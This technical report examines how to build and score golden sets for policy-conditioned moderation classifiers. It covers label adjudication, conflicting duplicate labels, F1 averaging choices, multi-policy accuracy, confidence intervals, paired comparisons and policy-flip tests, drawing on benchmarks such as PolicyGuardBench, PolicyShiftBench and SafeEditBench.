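**Adjudication** works best when the adjudicator can speak for the policy's owner, because the label then records the intended reading even if the text doesn't express it. Nobody from Bluesky adjudicated ModerationBench, so its disputed labels record a third researcher's judgement. Alipour and colleagues treated the last action on each comment as correct because that decision stood. Human moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had on average 51 days more experience than the moderator they reversed, which is a modest reason to trust the later decision.

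Adjudicated labels are least reliable on the items that matter most for comparing classifiers, because informed people often disagree about those items. Majumdar and colleagues took the moderated posts that two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had labeled differently, and two of the researchers judged separately which model had made the better decision. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. The ranking of two models depends entirely on items like these, since items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect which one comes out ahead.

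**Accepting several answers** avoids penalising a reasonable reading of the policy. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) tested this at Reddit on more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model, none of which Reddit enforced. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, received the rules, the post and the proposed decision, and judged whether the rules clearly supported the decision, could reasonably support it, or did not support it. Decisions in the first two groups counted as defensible. On a random sample, the moderation model had an F1 of 45.7% against the human moderators' decisions, but 92.3% of its decisions were defensible.

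Comparing F1 with the share of defensible decisions overstates the effect of accepting every defensible decision, because F1 leaves out true negatives and the share includes them. A second sample of 19,899 decisions, which contained more contested cases, allows a fairer comparison. The model differed from the human decision 6,760 times, so its accuracy was 66%, while 87.3% of its decisions were defensible. Accepting every defensible decision therefore raised the score on that sample by about 21 points, compared with the 33-point gap the paper reports using F1. The difference is still large, but it depends on the judgement of a single auditing model, and a lenient auditor would raise every classifier's score.

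Accepting several answers has another drawback when there are only two verdicts, because a classifier can't get an item wrong if both are acceptable. The approach makes more sense where there are more than two outcomes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), an audit of tests that ask models to apply written rules, describes such a case from SOP-Bench. The benchmark's policy on fake web traffic makes suspension the default for medium-risk accounts but lets the investigator issue a warning instead. Of the 200 cases, 50 have suspension as the reference answer and 39 have a warning. A system that always applied the default would be marked wrong on those 39 and score at most 80.5%, without ever breaking the policy. If the test accepted both answers for medium-risk accounts, the system could score 100%, but it would still lose points for closing an account that should only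 have been suspended.

**Amending the policy** deals with the cause. O'Herlihy and Català had the auditing model review the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of the same community rules, from brief to detailed. The more specific text reduced the share of ambiguous cases by 10.8 percentage points. But they also argue that very specific rules can create loopholes, and Reddit deliberately writes some rules as broad principles so that moderators can handle unforeseen situations. A builder who makes such a policy more specific just to make the test cleaner may end up testing a policy that its owner would never adopt.

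An amendment can also reverse what a policy requires. SOP-Bench's policy on referral abuse originally required the system to pick the category with the highest score. In one case, "No Violation" had four points and a category requiring account closure had three. Under the policy, the right answer was to do nothing, but the reference answer was to close the account. The maintainers kept the reference answers and changed the policy to give priority to categories that require closure. All 200 reference answers fit the new text. The maintainer called the change a clarification, but the right answer in that case under the old text is wrong under the new one.

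### Identical inputs with conflicting labels

A builder can find some labelling problems without reading any policies, by searching for identical items with different labels. Xiao and Cai ran this check on the "strict" version of PolicyGuardBench, in which no agent record appears in both the training and the test data. Among the 11,545 test items, they found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, 143 items in all.

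In one pair, the policy prohibits access to the account pages of an administration system when the risk is high. The record shows that the agent clicked "REPORTS" and then took an action listed only as "unknown". One copy is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation".

A deterministic classifier always returns the same verdict for the same input, so it can't match every label when identical inputs are labeled differently. In a group with two "violation" labels and one "no violation" label, it must disagree with at least one. The minimum number of disagreements in a group is the count of its less common label. The sum of these minimums over the 60 groups is 61, so no deterministic classifier can match more than 11,484 of the 11,545 labels, an accuracy of 99.5%.

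The 61 is a bound on consistency, not a count of proven errors, because the conflict alone isn't enough to tell why the labels differ. The written record may have lost information, so that two different sequences of actions ended up with the same description. Both labels could then be right about what the agent did. In ShARC, another benchmark in the audit, two identical inputs have different answers because of an annotation that the model isn't given. It's also possible that one of the labels is wrong, but the more common label in a group isn't necessarily the correct one, so Xiao and Cai don't propose corrected labels for these groups.

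The number of wrong labels could also be much higher than 61, because the check can't detect errors in items that have no duplicate or errors that all copies of an item share. When people relabelled the 287 sampled pairs, they disagreed with about 10% of the benchmark's labels. At that rate, a new reader would dispute nearly 1,200 labels in the strict test split, though many of those disagreements would be matters of interpretation.

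Better splitting doesn't remove conflicting labels. In the original version of PolicyGuardBench, 592 agent records appeared in both the training and test data, and in the strict version none do. But both versions contain the same labelled items, so they have the same 279 conflicting groups across training and test data combined. The original test split had only 22 such groups, partly because more of the conflicting copies were divided between training and test data.

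Anyone with the dataset can confirm the conflicting labels by repeating the search, whereas most of Xiao and Cai's other findings depend on readings of policies and cases that language models helped with and no domain expert checked. The search's main limitation is that it finds only exact copies, so it would miss two items that differ by a comma.

### When old verdicts can be rescored

Correcting a label can change a system's score even if the system isn't run again. In RuleArena Tax, also in the audit, models calculate a tax bill from official forms. One step on the form is to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program that generated the reference answers left out the instruction to enter zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387. The correct result under the form was a bill of $703, but a model that gave this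 answer got no credit.

Xiao and Cai restored the missing instruction, which changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. They then rescored the responses they had already collected from three models. Accepted answers rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna, and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. The gap between Haiku and Gemma shrank from 14 answers to 4. One of Haiku's answers was no longer accepted, because it had reached the same wrong total as the faulty program through a different calculation.

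Rescoring was legitimate here because correcting the benchmark did not change the models' input. Similarly, after correcting a golden set, you can rescore a policy-conditioned classifier's saved verdicts if the policy, the content and the question are all unchanged; otherwise, the classifier has to run again.

| Change to the golden set | Can the builder reuse saved verdicts? |
|---|---|
| Correct a golden label that contradicts the policy | Yes |
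| Fix a fault in the scoring program | Yes |
| Accept a second verdict as correct | Yes, but the score now measures something different |
| Drop unsettled or conflicting items | Yes, with the number of items before and after |
| Add a definition or exception to the policy | No |
| Restore missing content, such as the thread around a post | No |

Every item that uses a policy needs a new verdict after the policy is amended, including the clear ones, because the classifier reads the whole policy each time. A sentence added to settle one borderline case may change its verdict on a post it used to get right.

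Reviewers should correct the labels without seeing the classifier's verdicts, as *Write Once, Check Many* reports doing. A reviewer who checks only the items where the classifier disagreed with the label will find the label errors that lowered its score but miss those that raised it.

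## Scoring the verdicts and stating the uncertainty

Once the golden labels are fixed, an evaluator can count a classifier's right and wrong verdicts under each policy. The evaluator can combine these counts into one score in several ways, and the choice can change which classifier scores highest. The score also needs a margin of error, because another sample of posts and policies would have given a different number.

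### Averaging over policies

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, produce these results on a set with three policies and 360 violations:

| Policy | Violations | A: caught / wrongly flagged | A: F1 | B: caught / wrongly flagged | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 300 | 276 / 24 | 92% | 255 / 45 | 85% |
| Harassment | 30 | 12 / 6 | 50% | 24 / 6 | 80% |
| Drug sales | 30 | 24 / 6 | 80% | 24 / 6 | 80% |
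| **Unweighted mean** | | | **74%** | | **82%** |
| **Pooled** | 360 | 312 / 36 | **88%** | 303 / 57 | **84%** |

The unweighted mean of the three policies' F1 scores is often called macro F1. Pooled F1, or micro F1, is a single F1 computed from the combined counts for all three policies. A has the higher pooled F1 because five in six violations are hate speech, where it does better than B. A misses most of the harassment, so B has the higher unweighted mean.

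Pooled F1 depends on how many violations of each kind the builder collected, and it can be high even when the classifier fails on one policy. The unweighted mean gives every policy the same weight, including those with very little data. If B had missed three more harassing posts, its harassment F1 would have dropped to 74%, and its mean F1 would have dropped by two points. Neither average is much use to an adopter that only wants to detect harassment, so evaluators should always report the F1 for each policy next to the average.

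A very permissive policy may have no violations in the test set. A classifier that correctly flags nothing then has an undefined F1, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. The evaluator has to score the policy as 0%, score it as 100%, or leave it out. In a test with five policies, the choice between 0% and 100% moves the unweighted mean F1 by 20 points.

F1 can also be misleadingly high for a classifier that flags nearly everything. If half the items are violations, flagging all of them gives 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. Half the items in AdaptiveSafety, the test set of AI agents' records, are violations. Feng and colleagues report an F1 of 66.9% on it for DynaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version and 66.2% for Laya-Typed-Decisions, a model that returns a probability for each rule. The two models' accuracies were 67.3% and 52.3%. Laya-Typed-Decisions flagged about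 913 of the 1,000 items, but its software cut off part of every input, so this result is poor evidence about the model itself.

Feng and colleagues also computed an F1 that treats "allowed" as the class to detect and averaged it with the usual F1. This average clearly separates DynaGuard (67.3%) from Laya-Typed-Decisions (42.5%). The average is also called macro F1, although it is taken over the two verdicts instead of over policies.

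### Naming the broken rule

A classifier can correctly flag an item for the wrong reason, especially when the policy has dozens of rules. Feng and colleagues therefore asked models to list every rule that an item broke, and gave credit for an exact match only if the list was completely right. Their percentages imply these counts for two general-purpose models:

| AdaptiveSafety | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
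|---|---|---|
| Compliant items correctly allowed (of 500) | 292 | 394 |
| Violations caught (of 500) | 469 | 327 |
| Violations caught with exactly the right rules | 235 | 216 |
| Accuracy of the verdict | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| Exact match on the rules | 52.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-5.2 named the right rules for only half of the violations it caught. Gemini has the higher exact-match score only because it allowed more of the compliant items, for which the correct list of broken rules is empty. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the violations. An adopter that has to tell users which rule they broke would want exact match on violations alone, which neither percentage measures.

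Rule-level F1 pools the decisions about each rule, so it gives partial credit. GPT-5.2 led on this measure, 56.5% to 51.2%. It found more of the broken rules, but more than half of the rules it named had not been broken.

Gemini's scores also depend on how Feng and colleagues treated malformed answers. They counted all 103 Gemini answers that failed the format check as errors. The check rejected even a correct list of rules if the rules were in the wrong order. Without malformed answers, Gemini's accuracy would be 80.4% and GPT-5.2's 76.3%, which reverses their ranking. Counting these answers as errors is reasonable, because an adopter can't act on an answer its software can't read. But better instructions might fix a formatting problem, so the number of malformed answers is worth reporting separately.

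### OpenAI's internal test

OpenAI used a form of exact match for its internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard. It gave each model several policies at once and checked the verdict under every one. An input counted as correct only if all the verdicts matched the golden labels. The share of correct inputs is the multi-policy accuracy:

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% |
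| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

OpenAI made the two safeguard models by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models. This training is associated with gains of 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. OpenAI calls it especially surprising that both safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, given their small size.

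The technical report doesn't give the number of policies or inputs, the share of inputs that break no policy, or any confidence intervals, and it doesn't describe who assigned the labels. Without these facts, readers can see how the six models rank on this test but not how often any of them applies a single policy correctly.

The number of policies matters because an input with more policies has more chances to fail. The same is true of any test that requires several things at once. For example, *SWE-IF* (2025) tested coding models on instructions about how to write a program and found that most advanced models scored below 50% on tasks with three or more instructions.

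If a classifier has the same accuracy p under each of k policies, and its errors are independent, then

multi-policy accuracy = p^k, so p = (multi-policy accuracy)^(1/k)

OpenAI did not publish k, so the following figures are only an illustration:

| Number of policies (k) | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, per policy | gpt-oss-120b, per policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.0% | 57.0% | 11 points |
| 5 | 85.7% | 79.9% | 6 points |
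| 10 | 92.6% | 89.4% | 3 points |
| 20 | 96.2% | 94.5% | 2 points |

A score of 46.3% could therefore come from a poor classifier tested under two policies or a good one tested under twenty. The same 13.8-point gap could reflect a large or small difference per policy.

### When errors are not independent

Errors on the same input probably occur together. A classifier that misses the sarcasm in a post may misjudge that post under every policy that prohibits insults. Such errors affect fewer inputs than the same number of errors spread across different inputs, so multi-policy accuracy is higher than p^k, and the conversion overstates the accuracy per policy.

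*Sanzaru* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which teams of models cut wires by following a manual. Teams succeeded 79% of the time in a variant that required one cut. If cuts were independent, teams would have made all five cuts in a longer variant 31% of the time, but they did so 52% of the time, because a team that had worked out the first cut could use the same method for the rest. Anyone who knew only the 52% and assumed independence would have estimated 88% per cut, nine points too high. The comparison is descriptive, since each model had only nine attempts at each variant.

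Correlation between failures can even reverse the ranking of two models. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with up to 12 requirements, each checkable by a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of the individual requirements and met every requirement in 39.4% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 405B met more of the individual requirements (46.4%) but met all of them in only 12.4% of the tasks. Vasileva attributes such gaps to differences in how strongly each model's failures are correlated. Formatting may account for part of Gemini's result, since more than half of its answers lacked the required tags and a badly formatted answer can fail many checks at once. In moderation, an unreadable answer would likewise make every verdict on an input wrong.

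Vasileva found almost no correlation between failures for most pairs of requirements, with an average of 0.067 on a scale where 1 means that two failures always coincide. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how far this holds for moderation policies or for the inputs in OpenAI's test.

A reader who knew k could still set limits on the average accuracy per policy without assuming anything about correlation. Each failed input has between one and k wrong verdicts. If k is 10 and a system fails on 53.7% of inputs, between 5.4% and 53.7% of its verdicts are wrong, so its average accuracy per policy is between 46.3% and 94.6%. For gpt-oss-120b, the range is 32.5% to 93.3%. Because these ranges overlap, the model with the lower multi-policy accuracy could have the higher accuracy per policy. This is unlikely for two such closely related models, but the published scores don't rule it out.

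Accuracy may also differ between policies. A classifier with independent errors that is 99% accurate under nine policies and 51% accurate under the tenth would have a multi-policy accuracy of about 47%. Its average accuracy would be 94%, and it would work very well for an adopter that didn't need the tenth policy. OpenAI could have revealed such a pattern by publishing the accuracy for each policy.

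Wrong golden labels also affect multi-policy accuracy more than single-policy accuracy. If 5% of the labels were wrong, independently of each other, a classifier that applied ten policies perfectly would match all ten labels on about 60% of inputs. A low score may therefore partly reflect labelling errors, and OpenAI gives no figure for agreement between labellers that would help readers judge how much.

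### The classifier that never flags anything

A program that always answers "allowed" is correct only on inputs that break no policy, so its multi-policy accuracy equals the share of such inputs. If that share were 40% in OpenAI's test, the program would beat both gpt-oss models. If it were 5%, the 32.5% score would be much more impressive.

On DynaBench, 276 of the 543 dialogues comply with their policy, so a program that never flagged anything would score 50.8% on exact match. The original Laya model, whose software cut off part of every input, scored 49.9%. Its rule-level F1 was 3.4%, which shows that it found almost none of the violations.

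F1 exposes this behaviour because a classifier that catches no violations scores 0%. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, the small model Qwen3.5-2B had an accuracy of 49.0% and an F1 of 0% under held-out policies. That test also gives the model several policies at once, seven per image, but requires only one overall verdict. The correct verdict is "unsafe" if any of the seven policies blocks the image. A model can therefore give the correct verdict while applying the wrong policy, a mistake that multi-policy accuracy would catch.

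Multi-policy accuracy is easier to interpret if the evaluator reports it separately for inputs that break at least one policy and inputs that break none. Suppose 40% of inputs break none. A classifier could reach 46.3% accuracy overall by getting 46.3% of each group right, or by getting all of those inputs right and only 10.5% of the rest.

### Confidence intervals

Test items are a sample from a much larger number of posts that the classifier might see. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true score in 95% of repeated tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators report the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary between samples. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the formulas are

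standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

The same formulas work for multi-policy accuracy, where the model gets each input either right or wrong. If OpenAI had used 500 inputs, the interval for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b would be 46.3% ± 4.4 points, which includes gpt-5-thinking's score. With 5,000 inputs, the interval would narrow to ± 1.4 points and exclude that score.

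The formula works poorly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, cites evidence that such intervals are unreliable for a few hundred items or fewer. In the human check of DynaBench, for example, annotators agreed with 24 of 25 labels. The formula gives an interval from 88% to 104%, even though agreement cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 80% to 99%.

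F1 needs another method because it is a ratio of totals, not an average of scores for single items. The usual choice is the bootstrap:

1. Draw n items at random from the test set of n items, returning each one before drawing the next, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute F1 on the drawn items.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

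The F1 of 73% for the table of 200 verdicts near the start of this report has a bootstrap interval of about 63% to 81%. A larger test doesn't necessarily give a narrower interval, because true negatives don't count toward F1. In the earlier example of 1,000 random posts, the F1 of 60% has a wider interval, about 44% to 73%, because only the 27 violations and the 15 wrongly flagged posts affected it. Precision is also hard to estimate when violations are this rare.

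These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of items. A model that writes out its reasoning may also give a different verdict when it reads the same item again. *PolicyShiftGuard* reports error bars from three repeated runs, which measure this variation but not the effect of choosing other images or policies. Miller recommends averaging over repeated runs to reduce the noise in each item's score, but counting the repeats as independent items would make the interval too narrow.

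Neither kind of interval accounts for uncertainty in the golden labels. When a language model assigns the labels, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt can affect them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied this effect in safety and political ideology applications and found that standard errors that ignored it were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones.

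### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems have judged the same items, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between their scores on each item and computes the standard error of those differences. Comparing the systems' separate intervals wastes information, because some items are hard for both systems and lower both scores without affecting the gap.

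When each item is scored right or wrong, the gap in accuracy between two systems depends only on the items that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose OpenAI's test had 1,000 inputs, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got 463 right while gpt-5-thinking got 432.

| Only gpt-oss-safeguard-120b right | Only gpt-5-thinking right | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 50 | 3.1 points | 0.9 to 5.3 points |
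| 231 | 200 | 3.1 points | −1.0 to 7.2 points |

In the first case, the lead is larger than chance alone would plausibly produce, and in the second it might be due to chance. Both cases would give exactly the scores OpenAI published, so only someone with the verdicts on each input can tell them apart.

An unpaired comparison, which uses only the two scores, would need about 2,000 independent inputs before the interval for the 3.1-point gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-5-thinking excluded zero. The 13.8-point gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-120b would need only about 95. It is therefore much safer to claim that OpenAI's extra training helped on this test than that the resulting model beats gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI describes a difference on one of its public datasets as not statistically significant, without naming the statistical test it used. It doesn't discuss statistical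 significance for any of the internal scores.

In Miller's example, a paired test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. The number depends on how strongly the two systems' scores are correlated, so an error bar on each model's score can't replace a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point about leaderboards, where one error bar per model cannot in general serve every comparison. Publishing the verdict on each item would let readers make whichever comparison they need. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does the calculation from a table of these verdicts.

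### Items that share a policy or a post

All of these calculations assume that items are independent, but golden sets often contain hundreds of items with the same policy. If a classifier misreads the policy, it may get many of them wrong together.

Qiu measured the effect on maths problems written from templates, where problems from one template differ only in details such as names and numbers. A model's score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across samples. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was as narrow as with 100 templates and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

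The variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ measures how similar the scores within a group are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical scores. For the maths templates ρ was about 0.74. For coding tasks taken from the same software project it was only about 0.037, but even a value this small has a large effect when groups are big. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate on 1,000 items, with 100 under each of ten policies, and ρ is 0.037. The design effect is 4.7, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 214 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Nobody appears to have published ρ for moderation policies, so the right correction for a real test could be larger or smaller.

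To allow for this in a bootstrap, the evaluator resamples whole policies, with all their items, instead of single items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples all the paraphrases of a question together in the same way and describes this as the standard remedy. If several policies came from one original, as with the variants that Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote from each seed policy, the evaluator should resample them as one group. CoPE's seven subjects, with one seed each, would then count as seven groups, no matter how many thousands of posts the team had labelled.

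With so few groups, even this method gives intervals that are too narrow. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, the intervals from bootstrapping over templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%. If every item comes from a single policy, the bootstrap can't estimate the variation between policies. Qiu brought coverage for single-attempt scores to between 93% and 98% by estimating ρ from other data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. A developer could do the same with results from earlier tests that used many policies.

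Posts need the same treatment when a test uses each one under several policies, because misinterpreting a post may cause errors under more than one of them. The 2,000 items in *PolicyShiftGuard*'s benchmark use only 265 images and 28 policies. Resampling by image would account for the repeated images but not the repeated policies. Grouping by policy is also difficult because every item contains seven policies. If each item has only one policy, an evaluator can compute the interval once by resampling posts and once by resampling policies, then report at least the wider interval.

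Multi-policy accuracy avoids part of this problem because it gives each input a single score, however many policies apply to it. But if OpenAI judged every input under the same ten policies, an interval computed by drawing inputs would apply to new inputs under those ten policies and would not cover the variation that an adopter introduces by writing an eleventh.

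## Testing whether the verdict follows the policy

Suppose an evaluator labels 100 posts under a strict policy and again under a lenient one. Fifty posts violate the strict policy, and 20 of those also violate the lenient one. The other 30 are policy flips, meaning the two policies require opposite verdicts on them. A policy-blind classifier that always applies the strict policy perfectly gets all 100 verdicts right under the strict policy and 70 under the lenient one. Its accuracy is 170 out of 200, or 85%, and its F1 is 82%, but it gets none of the 30 flips right under both policies. Anyone using it with the lenient policy would wrongly remove 30 of every 100 posts. Testing on more posts of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the 85%.

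### Three controls

The simplest control is to rerun the test without the policy, leaving only a general instruction such as "flag content that breaks the rules". If the classifier scores 88% with the policy and 85% without it, the policy text added only three points. This control is imperfect because a classifier that always had a policy in its training inputs may behave oddly without one.

The golden labels alone show how well a policy-blind classifier could do. Without the policies, each flip becomes two identical inputs with conflicting labels, like those that Xiao and Cai found in PolicyGuardBench, so a policy-blind classifier can match only one of the two. If every post appears under two policies and a share f of the posts flip,

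highest policy-blind accuracy = 1 − f/2

A classifier that ignores the policy can score at most 95% when 10% of the posts flip, 85% when 30% do, and 50% when all of them do. A classifier that scores above this limit must have used something in the policy text, though possibly no more than its opening line. One that scores below the limit may still have used the policy and made other mistakes.

The second control is to swap the policy and see which verdicts change. In the example, the verdict should change on the 30 flips and stay the same on the other 70 posts. Evaluators need both counts because a classifier may respond only to a policy's general tone, flagging less of everything when the text sounds lenient. It could then flag the right number of posts under each policy but choose the wrong ones. Evaluators can also swap in a policy on an unrelated subject. For example, a classifier that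 uses the policy should easily clear a racist insult under a policy about drug sales, while one that ignores the policy will still flag it.

The third control is to score each flip as a pair, which counts as right only if both verdicts are right. Scored separately, the 60 verdicts on the flips would give the policy-blind classifier 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Scored as pairs, they give it 0%, while a coin would get 25% on average. Three very different classifiers can have the same accuracy in the example:

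| Classifier | Accuracy | Flip pairs right (of 30) | Verdicts that change on the other 70 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies the strict policy | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct under the strict policy, but under the lenient one stops flagging 15 flips and 15 real violations | 85% | 15 | 15 |
| Follows both policies, but gets 15% of verdicts wrong at random | 85% | about 22 | about 18 |

The third classifier changes more verdicts that should stay the same than the second does, but only because of random errors. Running each input several times would show this.

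### PolicyShiftBench

PolicyShiftBench, an image benchmark that the *PolicyShiftGuard* paper introduced in July 2026, uses pair scoring. Each of its 28 policies covers one of seven kinds of risk in a particular setting. For privacy, a social-media policy allows faces and licence plates but blocks identity documents, while a street-view policy blocks all three. The correct verdict on a photo of a car with a legible plate therefore flips between the two policies.

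Three vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a licence plate. A program then applied each policy's rule to the majority answers to produce the labels. This makes it easy to trace why a label flipped, but a wrong answer about an image produces wrong labels under every policy that depends on that answer.

The benchmark has two splits of 1,000 items each, and half the items in each split should be blocked. The Adaptive split uses 130 images and 16 policies that also occur in the training data for the team's own models. The Shift split uses 152 images and 12 held-out policies.

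The paired measure is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). For each image and kind of risk, it takes every pair of items with opposite golden labels and computes the share of pairs in which the model got both right. It then averages these shares, so an image with many items counts no more than one with few. Suppose an image should be blocked in B items and allowed in P, and the model gets b and p of these right. It then has b × p correct pairs out of B × P, so the image's score is

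(b / B) × (p / P)

A model that gets both "block" items right but only one of the three "allow" items scores 1 × 1/3, or 33%, on that image. A model that blocks everything scores 1 × 0, or zero, because it gets every "allow" item wrong.

These are the results for some of the models, next to two simple baselines:

| Model | Adaptive F1 | Adaptive PSS | Shift F1 | Shift PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |
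| Tosses a coin | about 50% | about 25% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.9% | 2.0% | 56.1% | 2.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6% | 4.2% | 54.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.7% | 32.1% | 37.1% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 42.7% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0% | 45.4% | 74.2% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8% | 73.8% | 67.0% | 70.4% |

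On the Adaptive split, Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but is hard to distinguish from a program that blocks everything. Fifteen of the 19 outside models had an average PSS below the 25% expected from coin flips, mostly because they gave the same verdict whichever policy they received.

F1 and PSS can move in opposite directions. When Qwen3.5-4B reasoned in text before answering, its average F1 fell from 47.4% to 31.6%, but its PSS rose from 4.4% to 17.8%. During the development of PolicyShiftGuard-7B, shuffling the order and labels of the policies in the training data raised average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered PSS on the Shift split by 9.7 points. A developer who looked only at F1 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about policy following in both cases.

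The team then trained its models on matched pairs, in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it, and penalised them when their "unsafe" score wasn't sufficiently higher under the blocking policy. PSS measures almost the same thing, so PolicyShiftGuard-7B's large lead over outside models is unsurprising.

A model can have a high PSS and still fail to follow one of the policies. The only privacy policy in the Shift split is for a bank's identity checks, and it blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15.3% of the privacy items right, compared with 79.5% of the rest of the split. Gemini 3 Flash Preview got 92.0% of the privacy items right, so the policy is clear enough to follow. All four privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training data block identity documents. The model had apparently learned that an identity document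 is a violation, and it kept applying this rule when the policy required the reverse. These errors probably had little effect on its PSS, because a flip requires two policies and the split has only one for privacy. Evaluators should therefore include policies that reverse a familiar rule, as well as ones that relax or tighten it.

Internal reviewers did the human audit in two parts. Reviewers who saw the image and the policies but not the golden label matched the label on 88% of Adaptive items and 90% of Shift items. Reviewers who also saw the label judged it reasonable 95% of the time on both splits. The 95% is probably too high, since people tend to accept an answer that looks plausible. The paper doesn't report the number of items in either part or a PSS for the reviewers. If their errors on the two sides of a pair were independent, 88% accuracy would mean getting about 77% of pairs right.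 By that rough estimate, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's 73.8% on the Adaptive split is close to what careful readers achieve, and the remaining gap may reflect the labels as much as the model.

### Five levels of strictness

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduced SafeEditBench in March 2026, a benchmark that varies both the policy and the content. An image-editing model changed only the harmful part of unsafe images from an existing dataset, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled 62 pairs of original and edited images under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranges from 0% under L1, the most permissive policy, to 59% under L5, which prohibits even a kiss.

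The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the labels of a single level and tested it on all five. It used either supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the labels, or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts that the model generates itself. The L1 column shows accuracy, because no image violates L1, and the other columns show F1:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
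|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Supervised, L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised, L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| Supervised, L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |
| Reinforcement, L1 | 50.0% | 20.6% | 35.0% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Reinforcement, L4 | 43.2% | 19.2% | 38.6% | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| Reinforcement, L5 | 42.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

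The collapse after supervised training on L1 is unsurprising, because every label in that training set was "safe" and the model could fit the labels without using its input. Training on L4 is a better test, because about half the images are unsafe at that level. It raised the model's F1 by about three points under L4 but lowered it by 12 under L5, which suggests that the model had learned L4's boundary and become worse at applying a stricter one.

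After supervised training on L5, the model scored about seven points lower on L1 and one point lower on L2 than the untrained model, and higher on the other three levels. The paper describes the drop on L1 and L2 as severe. With so few images, however, seven points is about eight verdicts, so this part of the evidence is weak. Reinforcement learning caused less damage, but it raised the F1 under L5 by only 2.5 points, compared with 14 for supervised training.

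These scores are also hard to compare across levels because the share of violations differs. Flagging every image would give an F1 of about 74% under L5, and only the model with supervised training on L5 scores higher. GLM-4V-9B had an accuracy of 0% under L1, so it flagged every harmless image, yet its F1 under L5 was 73.4%. Pair scoring would make this failure easy to see. SafeEditBench has the labels for pair scoring, since all five policies apply to the same images and the correct label changes for 59% of them between L1 and L5, but the paper reports only the scores at each level.

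### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A verdict should also stay the same when only the wording of the policy changes. An adopter's lawyers may put a rule into the passive voice or move the exceptions to the top of the page, but this should not change which posts are removed.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests whether the verdict follows the policy when language models act as safety judges. A safety judge reads a policy and a record of what an AI agent did, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers took 500 records from two public datasets, ASSEBench and R-Judge, and wrote a base policy with six criteria, such as sharing user data without authorisation. They ran one judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on all 500 records and the others on smaller samples.

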